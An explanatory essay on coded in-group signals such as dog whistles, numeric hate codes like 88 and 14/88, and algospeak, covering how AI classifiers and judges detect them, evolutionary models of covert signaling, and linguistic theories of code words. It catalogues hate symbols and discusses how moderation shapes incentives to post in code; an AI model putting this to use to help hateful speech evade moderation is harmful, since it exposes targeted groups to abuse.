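# Coded in-group signals and the AI systems that judge harm

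## What coded signals are and how automated systems judge them

A coded signal is a word, number, emoji, gesture or image with a meaning that an in-group understands and outsiders usually miss. Some coded signals are private jokes or professional shorthand. Others express contempt for a group of people, and platforms now rely heavily on software to find these signals. A dog whistle is a coded signal that seems innocent to the general public but has a second, often hostile, meaning for the in-group. The name comes from the whistle that dogs can hear but people cannot.

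In July 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave a speech in Washington about the divide between America's leadership class and what he called the "great American middle". The prepared text, *Senator Josh Hawley’s Speech at the National Conservatism Conference* (2019), uses the word "cosmopolitan" a dozen times to describe an elite, a class, an economy and an agenda. Many listeners would have taken this as criticism of worldly, well-connected professionals. Others heard an old charge against Jews. The Times of Israel recounted in *Senator’s speech an anti-Semitic dog whistle or poli-sci speak?* (2019) that Stalin popularized "rootless cosmopolitan" as a smear and that the Nazis used the word too. Hawley replied that he was using the term as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum does, for a person whose first allegiance is to all humanity. Nussbaum declined to comment on the speech,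 but said that people had often attached the label to Jews to imply disloyalty. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organization, found nothing outwardly antisemitic in the speech but asked Hawley to be more careful, because some of his phrases might resonate with extremists.

The ADL could leave the question of intent open. A moderation system that has to remove a post or leave it up cannot.

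Numbers pose the same problem, with even fewer clues to their meaning. H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, so neo-Nazis write 88 for "Heil Hitler". But 88 can also be a birth year, a highway, a street address or a price, and several East Asian cultures consider it lucky. Chinese drivers pay a great deal for licence plates with an eight, according to The Open University. The ADL notes in its catalogue entry *88* that ham radio operators use the number for "hugs and kisses" and that well-known NASCAR drivers have raced under it. The Simon Wiesenthal Center warns in *What 88, 14/88, and Other Numeric Hate Codes Mean* that anyone who treats the number alone as evidence will often misread it. The pairing 14/88 is harder to explain as coincidence, since 14 stands for a fourteen-word white supremacist slogan.

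### The kinds of coded signal

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest classification of dog whistles. It labels each one by register (mainstream politics or the internet), persona (the identity the speaker signals to the in-group, an idea from linguistics) and type (what the signal does). The table condenses the paper's thirteen types into four groups.

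| Group | How it works | Example | Terms in glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | An emoji, abbreviation or image marks the user as a member | Triple parentheses (antisemitic) | 35 |
| In-group names and references | Members name themselves, or allude to something only members know | "Wonder-working power" (evangelical Christian) | 52 |
| Substitutes for a group's name | A stereotype, an unrelated word, a similar sound or a famous person stands for the target | "Cosmopolitan", "inner-city", George Soros | 135 |
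| Coded concepts and values | A policy, value, joke or theory carries a second meaning | "Law and order", "New World Order" | 118 |

Symbols and in-group references show insiders who is speaking without changing the literal message, while substitutes and coded concepts also change what the message means. When "cosmopolitan" is code for Jews in a hostile sentence, the decoded sentence is an attack on Jews, which an ordinary hate speech rule covers. A symbol in a username may only hint at who is behind the account, so a moderation system could understand it perfectly and still find no rule that it breaks.

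Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 English terms, with over 1,000 variant forms, from academic work, journalism, blogs and community wikis. Most of the terms come from the United States. The formal register has 193 and the online register 147, and racist, transphobic and antisemitic personae account for more than 70 terms each. Every entry includes an explanation with a linked source and at least one real example that identifies the speaker and setting. The labels are still judgments, and some are disputed. For example, the entry for "sex-based rights" cites an online essay for the hidden meaning that trans people threaten women's rights, but many people who use the phrase would reject that reading.

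Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge that they are outsiders to nearly all the groups in question, and that insiders have little reason to confirm a code. They also acknowledge that their glossary either lists a term or omits it, even though the term's harmless use may be more common than its coded one, as with "bankers" or "the Federal Reserve". They and later researchers have used the glossary to test language models and toxicity scores, so those tests have the same gaps.

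Civil society groups also keep catalogues, with more emphasis on images and numbers. The ADL's database covered just over three dozen symbols when it went online in October 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Extremist Icons Posted Online to Teach About Hate Groups*. The 2026 version lists 231, including numeric codes, acronyms, hand signs and prison gang tattoos. One batch of 36 additions included the "OK" hand gesture, WHYY reported in *The ‘OK’ hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate*. The investigative group Bellingcat maintains a similar glossary and, like the ADL, tells readers to judge every entry in context. The Simon Wiesenthal Center points out that an old list can miss current codes while still flagging numbers that extremists have abandoned.

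### Slurs, algospeak and ordinary slang

Nearly everyone who hears a slur recognizes its hostility. Mendelsohn and colleagues note that the words themselves make the meaning of most overtly hateful language clear, whereas nobody can tell what a dog whistle means from its words alone. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, since members of the targeted group use them among themselves with pride or affection.

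Algospeak is wording that people alter to get past automated moderation while keeping it understandable to a wide audience. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) stress that its users mean to exclude machines, whereas a coded language excludes other people. They place the two on one scale, on which more alteration means fewer readers can follow the message, and algospeak becomes coded language once most of the audience loses the meaning. The scale fits some codes better than others. Hawley used "cosmopolitan", a dictionary word, without altering it, and every listener understood a meaning. A detector that looks for odd spellings and stray emojis would therefore find nothing to flag in the word.

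In-group slang can be as opaque as a dog whistle and still be harmless. The ham radio operator's 88 meets the definition of a coded signal, as does the phrase in the title of *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a benchmark of coded language in Chinese online reviews. Some people also write in code for good reasons. Mendelsohn and colleagues mention citizens avoiding censorship under authoritarian governments and marginalized groups protecting themselves. Software good at spotting codes in general would expose these people too.

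### From labelled examples to a score, from a rule to a verdict

A harm classifier is a model that developers train on labelled examples. They write a policy, and annotators use it to mark thousands of texts as safe or unsafe. Training adjusts the model's weights until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. For a new text, the model typically combines the weighted features into one number, z, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z). The platform picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that such a classifier infers a policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, without ever being given the written one.

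The best-known example is Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and is closing at the end of 2026. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study it and criticized it on several grounds. Perspective scores a short text without any information about the writer, the target or the conversation. Mendelsohn and colleagues describe its score as the estimated probability that a reader would perceive the text as toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues question that interpretation because Jigsaw normalized the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, which no real platform resembles. Researchers chose different cut-offs for different studies, such as 0.7, and often didn't report them. Jigsaw also retrained the model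 without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic.

An AI judge is a general language model, or a vision-language model if the content includes images, that works directly from a policy or rubric written in plain language. An operator gives it the policy and the content, and it applies the policy and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is fine-tuned for this job, and a developer can revise its policy without retraining the model. Other systems take a written policy but return only a number. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, turns the relative likelihood of the answers "Yes" and "No" into a probability that the text violates the policy.

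A rubric defines what content is forbidden but seldom lists the codes people use to express it. Unless the operator adds them, the judge has to interpret the codes using what it learned in training.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its own model, and that reasoning over every post takes time and computing power. For some kinds of content, it therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and passes only the relevant posts to a reasoning model. If the small classifier misses a coded post, the more capable model never evaluates it.

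### Three points of failure

A system may never have learned what a code means. A classifier learns a code only if its training examples include the code with the right label, and the annotators who supply the labels are often outsiders. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) found that crowdworkers correctly judged whether a sentence contained a dog whistle only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. An annotator who misses a code and marks the post harmless teaches the model that the code is harmless. Systems can also miss abuse that nobody tried to disguise if the vocabulary is unfamiliar. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

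A system may also have the meaning available and fail to use it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, came close to isolating this problem with reclaimed slurs. They gave 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs, to four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective API, and compared the results with labels from members of the affected communities. One prompt stated only the task, and a second added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions, and no system agreed reliably with the community annotators. Slurs are not dog whistles, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a model will act on a distinction because it can explain it.

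In the remaining case, the system knows both meanings but cannot tell which one the writer intended. Someone who posts "88" might be a fan, a person born in 1988 or a neo-Nazi. The Simon Wiesenthal Center advises checking what appears beside the number, what else the account has posted and whether the pattern repeats. A model that receives one isolated sentence cannot check any of these. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) compares how humans and models interpret Discord messages from cybercrime communities when given different amounts of context.

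Even with more context, people cannot always tell whether a signal is coded. The Forward, in *Are ‘14’ And ‘88’ Nazi Dog Whistles In Border Security Document*, described a US government press release in which some readers saw both numbers as code. The press release's title began "We Must Secure", as the fourteen-word slogan does. Readers could see the whole document and its official source, but the newspaper still left open in its headline whether these were "just numbers".

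An evaluator can tell these failures apart by varying what an AI judge receives. If the judge cannot explain a term's in-group meaning when asked directly, it probably never learned it. If it explains the meaning correctly but still passes a post whose surroundings make the code obvious, it failed to apply what it had learned. If the verdict changes only when the evaluator adds the thread or the account history, the judge lacked context. A classifier returns only a score, so the evaluator cannot tell whether it never learned a meaning or failed to apply it.

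### Counting misses and false alarms

A miss is harmful content that a system passes as harmless. A false alarm is harmless content that it flags. Suppose that 1,000 posts contain the number 88 and that 50 of them use it as a neo-Nazi code. These counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded use | 30 | 20 (misses) | 50 |
| Ordinary use | 30 (false alarms) | 920 | 950 |
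| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 30 of 60, or 50%. Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 30 of 50, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 55% here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a system cannot get a good F1 by doing well on only one measure. Flagging every 88 would give perfect recall, but 5% precision and an F1 below 10%.

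Accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, is misleading when codes are rare. The system in the table judges 950 of 1,000 posts correctly, but a system that flags nothing would also get 950 right.

Precision also depends on how common the coded use is. Many tests use equal numbers of coded and innocent examples. On 500 of each, a system with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch 300 coded posts and raise about 16 false alarms. Its precision would be 95%, compared with 50% in the stream of posts above.

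Higher recall often comes with lower precision. On the Chinese review benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash found the largest share of the coded reviews but with somewhat lower precision, Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1. A platform worried about missing coded reviews could reasonably choose a different model from one worried about silencing innocent users.

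## Why people signal covertly: a mathematical model and a field test

Anyone who speaks in code accepts that some of the intended audience will miss the message. The Santa Fe Institute's *covert and overt political signaling online*, a short account of research on coded political speech, gives an example from the 1970s. A gay man could let a handkerchief show from his back pocket, and other gay men who knew the custom would understand it. A plain statement would have reached more of the men he hoped to meet, but it would also have reached everyone else, at a time when that could be dangerous.

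In *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*, Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018) present what they describe as the first formal model of covert signaling, and use it to work out when such a trade is worth making. They call a signal overt if anybody can understand it and covert if only people similar to the sender can. A dog whistle is covert, and so is a good deal of humour, since a joke often depends on unstated background that only some listeners share. Linguists who model personas with game theory study what one phrase conveys to different listeners, whereas Smaldino and colleagues take the meaning as given and study which kind of signal benefits the sender more.

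### The parts of the model

The model describes one large group whose members already cooperate, so cheating plays no role. They still differ in norms, values and identity. Two people count as similar if their traits overlap enough, and *s* is the chance that two people picked at random are similar. *s* can be low because the population is diverse or because people are strict about whom they count as similar.

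First, everyone sends a signal. An overt signal reaches a share *R* of the population, and each receiver learns whether the sender is similar to them. Dissimilar people don't notice a covert signal, and only a share *r* of similar people receive it, where *r* is smaller than *R*.

Receivers then like a sender who has signaled similarity and dislike one who has signaled dissimilarity. When they have picked up no signal from a sender, generous receivers stay neutral and churlish receivers dislike the sender. The probability that a receiver dislikes by default is α, which is 0 in a wholly generous population and 1 in a wholly churlish one.

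Finally, people pair up and receive a payoff. In a free-choice setting, they have some say over their partner. If one person likes the other, the odds that they pair up rise by a factor *w*L, and dislike lowers those odds by a factor *w*D. Similar partners earn 1 each and dissimilar partners earn nothing. In a forced-choice setting, chance or an authority assigns partners, as when a teacher puts two students on a joint project. Both earn 1 whatever their traits, but a person whose partner dislikes them loses *d*, and if the dislike is mutual, each loses a further δ. Free choice has weight *q* in people's lives, and forced choice has weight 1 − *q*.

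In the model, a strategy spreads if it does better than the most common one. Smaldino and colleagues leave open whether this happens because people imitate those who succeed or because they inherit habits.

### Why free choice favours overt signals

When people can choose their partners, finding a similar one matters most. An overt signal does this better than a covert one because it reaches more similar people and deters dissimilar ones.

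Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in ten is similar, overt signals reach half the population, and covert signals reach an eighth of similar people. Suppose also that liking doubles the odds of a pairing and dislike halves them, that receivers are generous, and that the sender knows nothing about anyone else. About 18% of an overt signaler's partners will be similar, compared with 11% for a covert signaler and 10% under random pairing. Smaldino and colleagues show that under free choice alone, covert signals never do better than overt ones, for any values the model permits. Churlishness does help, because avoiding everyone who has not signaled similarity means avoiding many dissimilar people.

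### The threshold under forced choice

Under forced choice, a person cannot choose similar partners, so a signal can change only the chance that the partner dislikes the sender. Comparing that chance for the two kinds of signal gives the central formula.

Take an overt signaler first. With probability *R* the partner has received the signal, and a share 1 − *s* of those partners are dissimilar and respond with dislike. With probability 1 − *R* the partner has received nothing and dislikes by default with probability α. The total chance of dislike is

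R(1 − s) + (1 − R)α

For a covert signaler, the partner is similar and has received the signal with probability *rs*, and likes the sender. In every other case the partner has noticed nothing, so the chance of dislike is

α(1 − rs)

Covert signaling pays when the second quantity is smaller than the first. Moving the α terms to one side gives α(R − rs) < R(1 − s), and dividing through by *R* gives the threshold

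α̂ = (1 − s) / (1 − (r/R)s)

Covert signals do better below α̂, and overt signals do better above it. The costs *d* and δ do not appear in the formula. They determine how much a given difference in dislike matters, but as long as at least one of them is above zero, they do not affect which signal does better.

With *s* = 0.1 and *r*/*R* = 0.25, the threshold is 0.9/0.975, or about 0.92. Nine strangers in ten are dissimilar, so an open declaration will antagonize most of those who hear it. Covert signaling is therefore the better strategy unless more than about 92% of receivers dislike by default. With *s* = 0.8 and the same ratio, the threshold drops to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Most people who hear an open declaration are now allies, and it reassures them. A covert signaler reaches fewer of these allies and leaves the rest with their default attitudes, so open signaling is better once more than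 25% of receivers dislike by default.

The table gives the chance of dislike in both cases, with *R* set to 0.5 and *r* to 0.125 for illustration.

| Receivers who dislike by default (α) | Overt, s = 0.1 | Covert, s = 0.1 | Overt, s = 0.8 | Covert, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 25% | 23% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 60% | 90% |

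Receivers also adapt. They gain nothing by disliking a partner they cannot avoid, and they lose δ if the partner dislikes them back. So under forced choice alone, if δ is above zero, receivers gradually become more generous until α falls below the threshold, and covert signals then take over.

### Three outcomes when both settings matter

Real life involves both free and forced choice, which have opposite effects. Smaldino and colleagues find that the full model settles into one of three states. They illustrate each with an example in which free and forced choice have equal weight, *d* is 0.1 and δ is 0.01.

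| Outcome | s | r/R | w<sub>L</sub> | w<sub>D</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert signals take over | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Overt signals take over | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Both persist | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.8 |

The top two rows differ only in how well people can avoid those they dislike. When avoidance works well, receivers do better by disliking others by default, and covert signalers gain nothing in a population of these churlish receivers.

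A low ratio *r*/*R* makes covert signals less favorable in the forced-choice formula, because they reassure fewer people, but more favorable in the full model. If similar people nearly always caught the signal, failing to notice one would be good evidence that the sender was dissimilar, and receivers would start to treat silence as a bad sign. When even insiders often miss the signal, silence remains ambiguous and receivers stay generous toward silent people.

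Covert signals are also favoured more when dislike is more harmful, but the effect soon tails off. If similarity is common in the population, covert signals are not favoured however harmful dislike is.

The assumption that fits politics least well is that dissimilar people never detect a covert signal, since political opponents listen closely to each other. Smaldino and colleagues say that letting some of them detect it "does not qualitatively change our analysis", though it may allow a third strategy, sending no signal at all, to spread. Among generous receivers, a covert signaler still attracts less dislike than an overt one if dissimilar people catch covert signals less often. But a person who sends no signal attracts no dislike, which is an advantage under forced choice that did not exist when covert signals were perfectly safe.

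In the 2018 model, everyone also has the same chance of meeting similar people, but members of a minority have a lower chance. Smaldino and Turner (2020), in *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations*, extend the theory to minorities with a second evolutionary model. They argue that covert signaling should be more common in "invisible" minorities, whose members seldom meet one another by chance. The general conditions that favor it are much the same as before. People are generous toward strangers, being discovered as dissimilar is harmful, and nobody can deal only with preferred partners. Smaldino and Turner say the theory is relevant to hate speech, humor, and the maintenance of diversity.

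### Measuring a signal that outsiders miss

The theory is hard to test because a researcher who lacks the inside knowledge will miss the signals. George W. Bush's remarks against the Dred Scott decision, the 1857 Supreme Court ruling that upheld slavery, are a well-known example. Hardly anyone would object to them, but many evangelical conservatives saw a parallel with *Roe v. Wade* and understood that he wanted the right to abortion overturned.

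The example appears in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (van der Does, Galesic and colleagues, 2022), the main empirical test of the theory. Smaldino is one of the paper's four authors, so the test is not independent of the theory. The researchers used different groups of readers to detect covert signals. If insiders recognize a message as political and outsiders do not, the gap between the two groups measures how covert the message is. The gap is near zero for a slogan that everyone understands and for a message that nobody understands.

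The researchers began with followers of eight far-left and far-right news accounts on Twitter and narrowed these down to the most politically engaged. They kept users whose own followers were either mostly engaged or mostly disengaged, because the theory predicts more coded speech in front of a mixed audience. They then collected these users' tweets from the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. After dropping replies, retweets and anything with an image or a news link, they drew a sample of 5,215 tweets from 1,409 accounts.

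Next, 1,992 raters from Amazon's Mechanical Turk each read 50 of the tweets. The raters came in roughly equal numbers from the far left, moderate left, moderate right and far right. For each tweet, they guessed the author's politics on a seven-point scale or marked the tweet as not political. They also reported how negatively they felt about the tweet and how offensive people like them would find it. 4,752 tweets received at least three ratings from each group.

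The researchers classed a tweet as potentially covert if raters from the radical wing of its author's party recognised its politics, while moderates placed it near the centre and took no offence. Radicals on the opposing side would have been a poor comparison group, since people highly motivated by opposition tend to know the other side's codes. In the usual account of covert signalling, by contrast, the enemy misses the signal.

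These criteria produced 164 candidates. The four researchers discussed them and picked 20 each of covert left, covert right, overt left and overt right. They later found that two of the covert right-wing tweets did not belong and excluded them from that category. The final selection therefore relied on expert judgment, and the tweets in the experiment are clear cases rather than a representative sample of political talk. In the wider pool, a larger fraction of political tweets were covert when the author's followers were politically mixed than when they were uniformly partisan.

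### What people shared with friendly and hostile audiences

The experiment had 481 participants from the same four political groups. They first said whether they liked, disliked or felt neutral about each of the 80 tweets. Then each participant saw the 40 tweets from their own side and chose which to share with an audience of ten. They earned one cent for every audience member who liked most of what they shared, and lost either half a cent or a full cent for every one who disliked most of it. Over eight rounds, van der Does and colleagues varied this penalty and the number of out-group members in the audience, which was one, four, six or nine. The out-group was the other party for half of the participants, and the more radical or more moderate wing of their own party for the rest.

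From likes and dislikes, van der Does and colleagues estimated that any reader would pick up the signal in an overt tweet with probability 0.8. For covert tweets, the probability was 0.6 for the in-group and 0.5 for the out-group, whereas the 2018 model sets the out-group probability at zero. The estimated gap between the groups was only 0.1, even though the researchers had chosen these tweets for being covert. The 0.5 may overstate detection, though, because it comes from dislikes, and a churlish reader can dislike a tweet without having decoded it.

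A simple payoff comparison shows what a participant who cared only about money should do. Let *x* be the out-group's share of the audience and *c* the cost of a dislike in cents. Leaving out the fixed payment, the expected earnings per round are

overt: 0.8 × [10(1 − x) − 10xc]

covert: 0.6 × 10(1 − x) − 0.5 × 10xc

The two are equal, and the better choice switches, at an out-group share of 40% when a dislike costs one cent and 57% when it costs half a cent. Even with nine opponents out of ten and the higher cost, covert tweets come out ahead by only 2.5 cents.

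As predicted, participants shared more covert tweets when they faced more opponents, but the shift was gradual. When the number of opponents rose from one to nine, participants shared about 0.73 more covert tweets per round (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.99), controlling for how many tweets they shared overall. In the high-cost condition, the increase between four and six opponents was 0.42 tweets (0.08 to 0.77). Participants who shifted toward covert tweets as opponents increased earned larger bonuses.

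The same change of audience had a much larger effect on how many tweets people shared. With nine opponents instead of one, they shared 5.38 fewer tweets per round (4.72 to 6.04), and most of those they dropped were overt. So people responded to a hostile audience mainly by sharing less, and what they still shared leaned toward coded tweets. That fits the quiet strategy that Smaldino and colleagues mentioned in passing better than it fits a straight switch from open to coded speech.

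Two predictions failed. Audience made no difference when the out-group was another wing of the participant's own party, and the data were about 43 times as probable under a model without that effect as under one with it. The tweets mostly attacked the other party, so a fellow partisan had little reason to object to them. The cost of a dislike also made no clear difference, and the data were about 17 times as probable under a model without that effect. Van der Does and colleagues note that the two cost conditions differed by at most 20 cents in total, which is a weak stand-in for losing a job or a friend. The prediction about the penalty for being disliked therefore remains untested at realistic stakes. Participants also chose from other people's tweets rather than writing their own, and the design does not show whether they were expressing an identity or trying to earn money.

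### A moderation system as one more receiver

None of these papers models a moderation system, so applying the theory to one is an inference. The theory fits reasonably well in some respects. People who post on a platform cannot choose their moderator, so the relationship is forced, and the moderator can penalize them by removing posts or suspending accounts. *Hashtags as signals of political identity* notes that white supremacists have likely used covert signals on Twitter to coordinate without being widely noticed.

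A system that leaves up whatever it does not recognize behaves like a generous receiver. It never belongs to the sender's in-group, so *s* is zero and the forced-choice threshold becomes 1. Coded wording is therefore safer than open wording unless the system penalizes everything it does not recognize. A platform could come close to that by removing every post that contains "88", but this would also remove posts by ham radio operators who use the number innocently.

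The experiment's payoff comparison can also include a moderator. Suppose a moderation system catches overt posts 80% of the time and covert posts 20% of the time, both invented figures, and charges a penalty *K* for each catch. Overt posters then lose 0.8*K* on average and covert posters 0.2*K*. With nine allies in an audience of ten and the higher cost of dislikes, overt tweets are worth 1.5 cents more than covert ones, so any penalty above 2.5 cents makes code the better choice, even with a mostly friendly audience. The added incentive to use code depends on the difference between the two detection rates. A system that caught both kinds equally often would give people no extra reason to write in code, though it would give them a reason to stay quiet. Fillies and colleagues describe a related trade-off for algospeak, between being understood and avoiding detection.

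This predicts little more than a direction. It doesn't predict how many people will turn to code or which words they will use, and the experiment suggests that many would post less instead.

The model also treats detection rates as fixed, whereas moderators learn. A platform with a hate speech policy has a reason to learn a group's signals, though ordinary outsiders often don't need to. *The evolution of identity signals for co-ordination in diverse societies* models people with several identities at once and finds that members of a large group can do as well as possible without learning the signals of a smaller group inside it. Dunivin and Smaldino (2024), in *Dynamics of covert signaling*, model an out-group that does learn, and again find three outcomes: signals may become permanent conventions, new ones may keep replacing those that outsiders have learned, or informative signals may never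 emerge. The outcome depends on how likely detection is and how severe its consequences are. By analogy, stricter moderation could drive a group through a succession of codes or could stop codes from forming, and a platform would need to estimate both quantities to predict which.

Van der Does and colleagues expected automated detectors of political speech to miss most, if not all, covert signals, but they did not test any detectors. A language model trained on a lot of in-group writing and the public glossaries might decode signals that most human outsiders would miss, so its detection rate has to be measured.

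Detecting a covert signal still would not show whether it is harmful, because the payoffs in the model are the same for a white supremacist avoiding a ban and a gay man avoiding arrest. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a taxonomy drawn from TikTok and Bluesky posts, likewise classifies coded language by how the writer has hidden the meaning rather than by who the writer is.

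## Where the hidden meaning sits: accounts from linguistics and philosophy

On a radio programme in 2014, the Republican congressman Paul Ryan described a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular, of men not working". Barbara Lee, a Democratic colleague, called this a thinly veiled racial attack and said that "inner city" and "culture" were code words for "black". Ryan replied that the comment had nothing to do with race. As The Philosophers' Magazine points out, Ryan could deny the racial meaning without contradicting himself, whether or not anyone believed him.

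The evolutionary model assumes that insiders receive a signal that other people miss. Linguists and philosophers disagree about what a hearer has to know to receive it. It could be a second meaning of the phrase, a stereotype about the places the phrase refers to, a custom among certain speakers, or what sort of person talks that way.

Two experiments produced results for these theories to explain. In 2007 the political scientist Ismail White showed participants an invented news story about two congressmen debating welfare. Depending on the version, the Democrat defended food stamps as a safety net for "African American", "inner city", "poor" or simply "American" families. Among white participants, prejudice against black people became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version, not in the one that named African Americans outright. Khoo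 (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, stresses how odd this main result is.

Two years earlier, Hurwitz and Peffley had asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons or on antipoverty programmes. Racial attitudes were strongly related to the answers when the question mentioned "violent inner city criminals", but unrelated when it mentioned only "violent criminals".

### A second meaning in the words

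"John stopped smoking" asserts that John doesn't smoke now and takes for granted that he once did. Linguists call the assertion at-issue content and the background assumption not-at-issue content. Someone who answers "That's false" disputes only the assertion, and has to interrupt the conversation to dispute the background assumption.

In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the philosopher Jason Stanley argues that code words carry their hostile message in their background content, separate from what the speaker asserts. If news media keep pairing the word "welfare" with pictures of black people, the claim that black people are lazy eventually becomes part of what the word means. A speaker who used "inner city" would be asserting something about a poor, crowded, high-crime urban area, and the background content would be that the people there are lazy and violent. A hearer would only need to know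 the full meaning of the phrase to recover the message.

Khoo objects that speakers can cancel the supposed background content. "John stopped smoking. He never smoked at all" is a contradiction. But a politician can say without contradiction that food stamps help many inner city families, most of them white, even if the claim is false. The politician can also say coherently that none of these families are lazy or violent. "Inner city" isn't ambiguous in the ordinary way either. A "funny man" need not be humorous, because "funny" also means strange, but it makes no sense to call a pastor who lives and works only in the suburbs an "inner city pastor". It would make sense if "inner city" could simply mean "poor and African American".

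In *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, McCready (2020) argues that nobody fully understands the slur "kraut" without knowing that it is derogatory, but a person can fully understand "welfare" without knowing its racial associations.

A defender of Stanley could answer that insiders speak their own dialect, in which the racial content is part of the meaning. McCready thinks insiders would then use the code just as naturally in private, where they don't need it. A better reply draws on *Dogwhistles as Inferences in Interaction* (Breitholtz and Cooper, 2021), which proposes that a dog whistle has a life cycle in which a deniable suggestion gradually becomes conventional meaning, much as some neutral words have become slurs. Stanley's theory would then fit older codes better than newer ones. Stanley has since moved away from that theory, and Beaver and Stanley (2023) use the idea of "resonance",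 the effects that words have on people whose social background has attuned them to respond.

### A stereotype the hearer already holds

Khoo's own theory is that code words aren't code for anything. "Inner city" means a kind of urban area, and hearers do the rest:

1. A politician says that a food stamp programme will mainly benefit inner city Americans.
2. The hearer already believes that inner cities are mostly home to poor African Americans.
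3. The hearer infers, perhaps without noticing, that the programme will mainly benefit poor African Americans.

The politician has asserted only the first line, and can truthfully say so. The hearer can deny being prejudiced, too. Khoo draws on the political scientist Tali Mendelberg, who argues that most Americans don't want to be seen as racist, by others or by themselves. A prejudiced person who reads that food stamps help African American families has no respectable reason at hand for opposing them. The "inner city" version provides one, because a person can object to spending more on cities. This would explain White's result. Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that the same deniability helps manipulative speech spread and seem more acceptable.

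The inference doesn't depend on what the politician intended. It would go through even if the politician had never heard of the stereotype.

The difficulty is that a belief about places should have the same effect whatever those places are called. McCready observes that "downtown neighborhoods" doesn't have the same effect as "inner city", and concludes that something about the expression itself must matter. Khoo had anticipated this objection and argued that people's beliefs are fragmented. Khoo borrows an example from Elga and Rayo, in which a man treats Charing Cross Road as running east to west when he walks to Leicester Square and north to south when he takes the train, although he knows it is one road. Someone could likewise believe that inner cities are mostly black without having the same belief about "densely populated urban areas".

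That saves the theory but weakens its predictions, because only an experiment can show which wording brings out which belief. Khoo acknowledges this, and also that the words "inner city" may instead prime thoughts of race without any inference. Two tests could distinguish the two explanations. If priming is enough, the effect should appear when a congressman merely complains that colleagues "like to talk about the 'inner city'", and also when the phrase flashes on a screen too briefly for people to notice.

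### An effect without a message

Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, questions whether the hearer recovers a message at all. Saul calls a dog whistle intentional if the speaker means to use the code, and unintentional if not. It is overt if the target audience knowingly receives a coded message, and covert if it works on people who don't notice it. The evolutionary model uses "covert" differently. A handkerchief in a back pocket is overt in Saul's sense, because the men who understood it knew they had received a signal.

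Saul classes "inner city" as covert. In the prison survey, the phrase made people with conservative racial attitudes more likely to favour prisons and people with liberal ones more likely to oppose them. Saul takes this as evidence that the phrase leads people to apply their existing attitudes to a question instead of adding a claim to the conversation. On this account, hearers must have attitudes about race for the phrase to affect them, but they don't need to know a code.

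The best-known case is a 1988 advertisement for George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign, which attacked his opponent, Michael Dukakis, over a prison furlough scheme. It showed a photograph of Willie Horton, a black prisoner who had raped a woman while on furlough, but never mentioned race. Racially resentful voters were more likely to favour Bush the more they saw of the advertisement, and this link began to weaken once Jesse Jackson publicly called it racist. Saul therefore compares a covert intentional dog whistle to a deception, which usually fails once the audience recognizes the speaker's intention. Journalists spread the Horton advertisement widely by replaying it in reports on negative campaigning. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles" and says that people who repeat a code unwittingly are still accountable for its effects.

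Saul's position also explains a case that is a problem for Stanley's, in which the word "welfare" conveys no contempt. A black speaker tells a left-wing black audience that her mother was on welfare while earning the engineering degree that lifted the family out of poverty.

Khoo's theory can explain much of this evidence, however. Suppose people who read about "inner city criminals" unconsciously infer that the question is about black criminals. Those who think the justice system treats black people fairly may then favour prisons, and those who think it doesn't may oppose them. The effect would also fade once someone mentioned race, because people would lose their non-racial excuse. Saul could answer that the survey measured only which attitudes people drew on, so there is no need to suppose they inferred a particular proposition. But Saul concedes that the racial liberals may have consciously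 recognized "inner city" as a euphemism. The survey results alone can't settle whether respondents were primed, drew an unconscious inference or knowingly decoded the phrase.

### A custom among some speakers

Some research assistants who ask survey questions about "inner city criminals" don't know what the study is measuring, but the phrase still has its coded effect on respondents. Quaranto uses this case in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* to argue that the code depends more on the linguistic community than on the speaker's mind.

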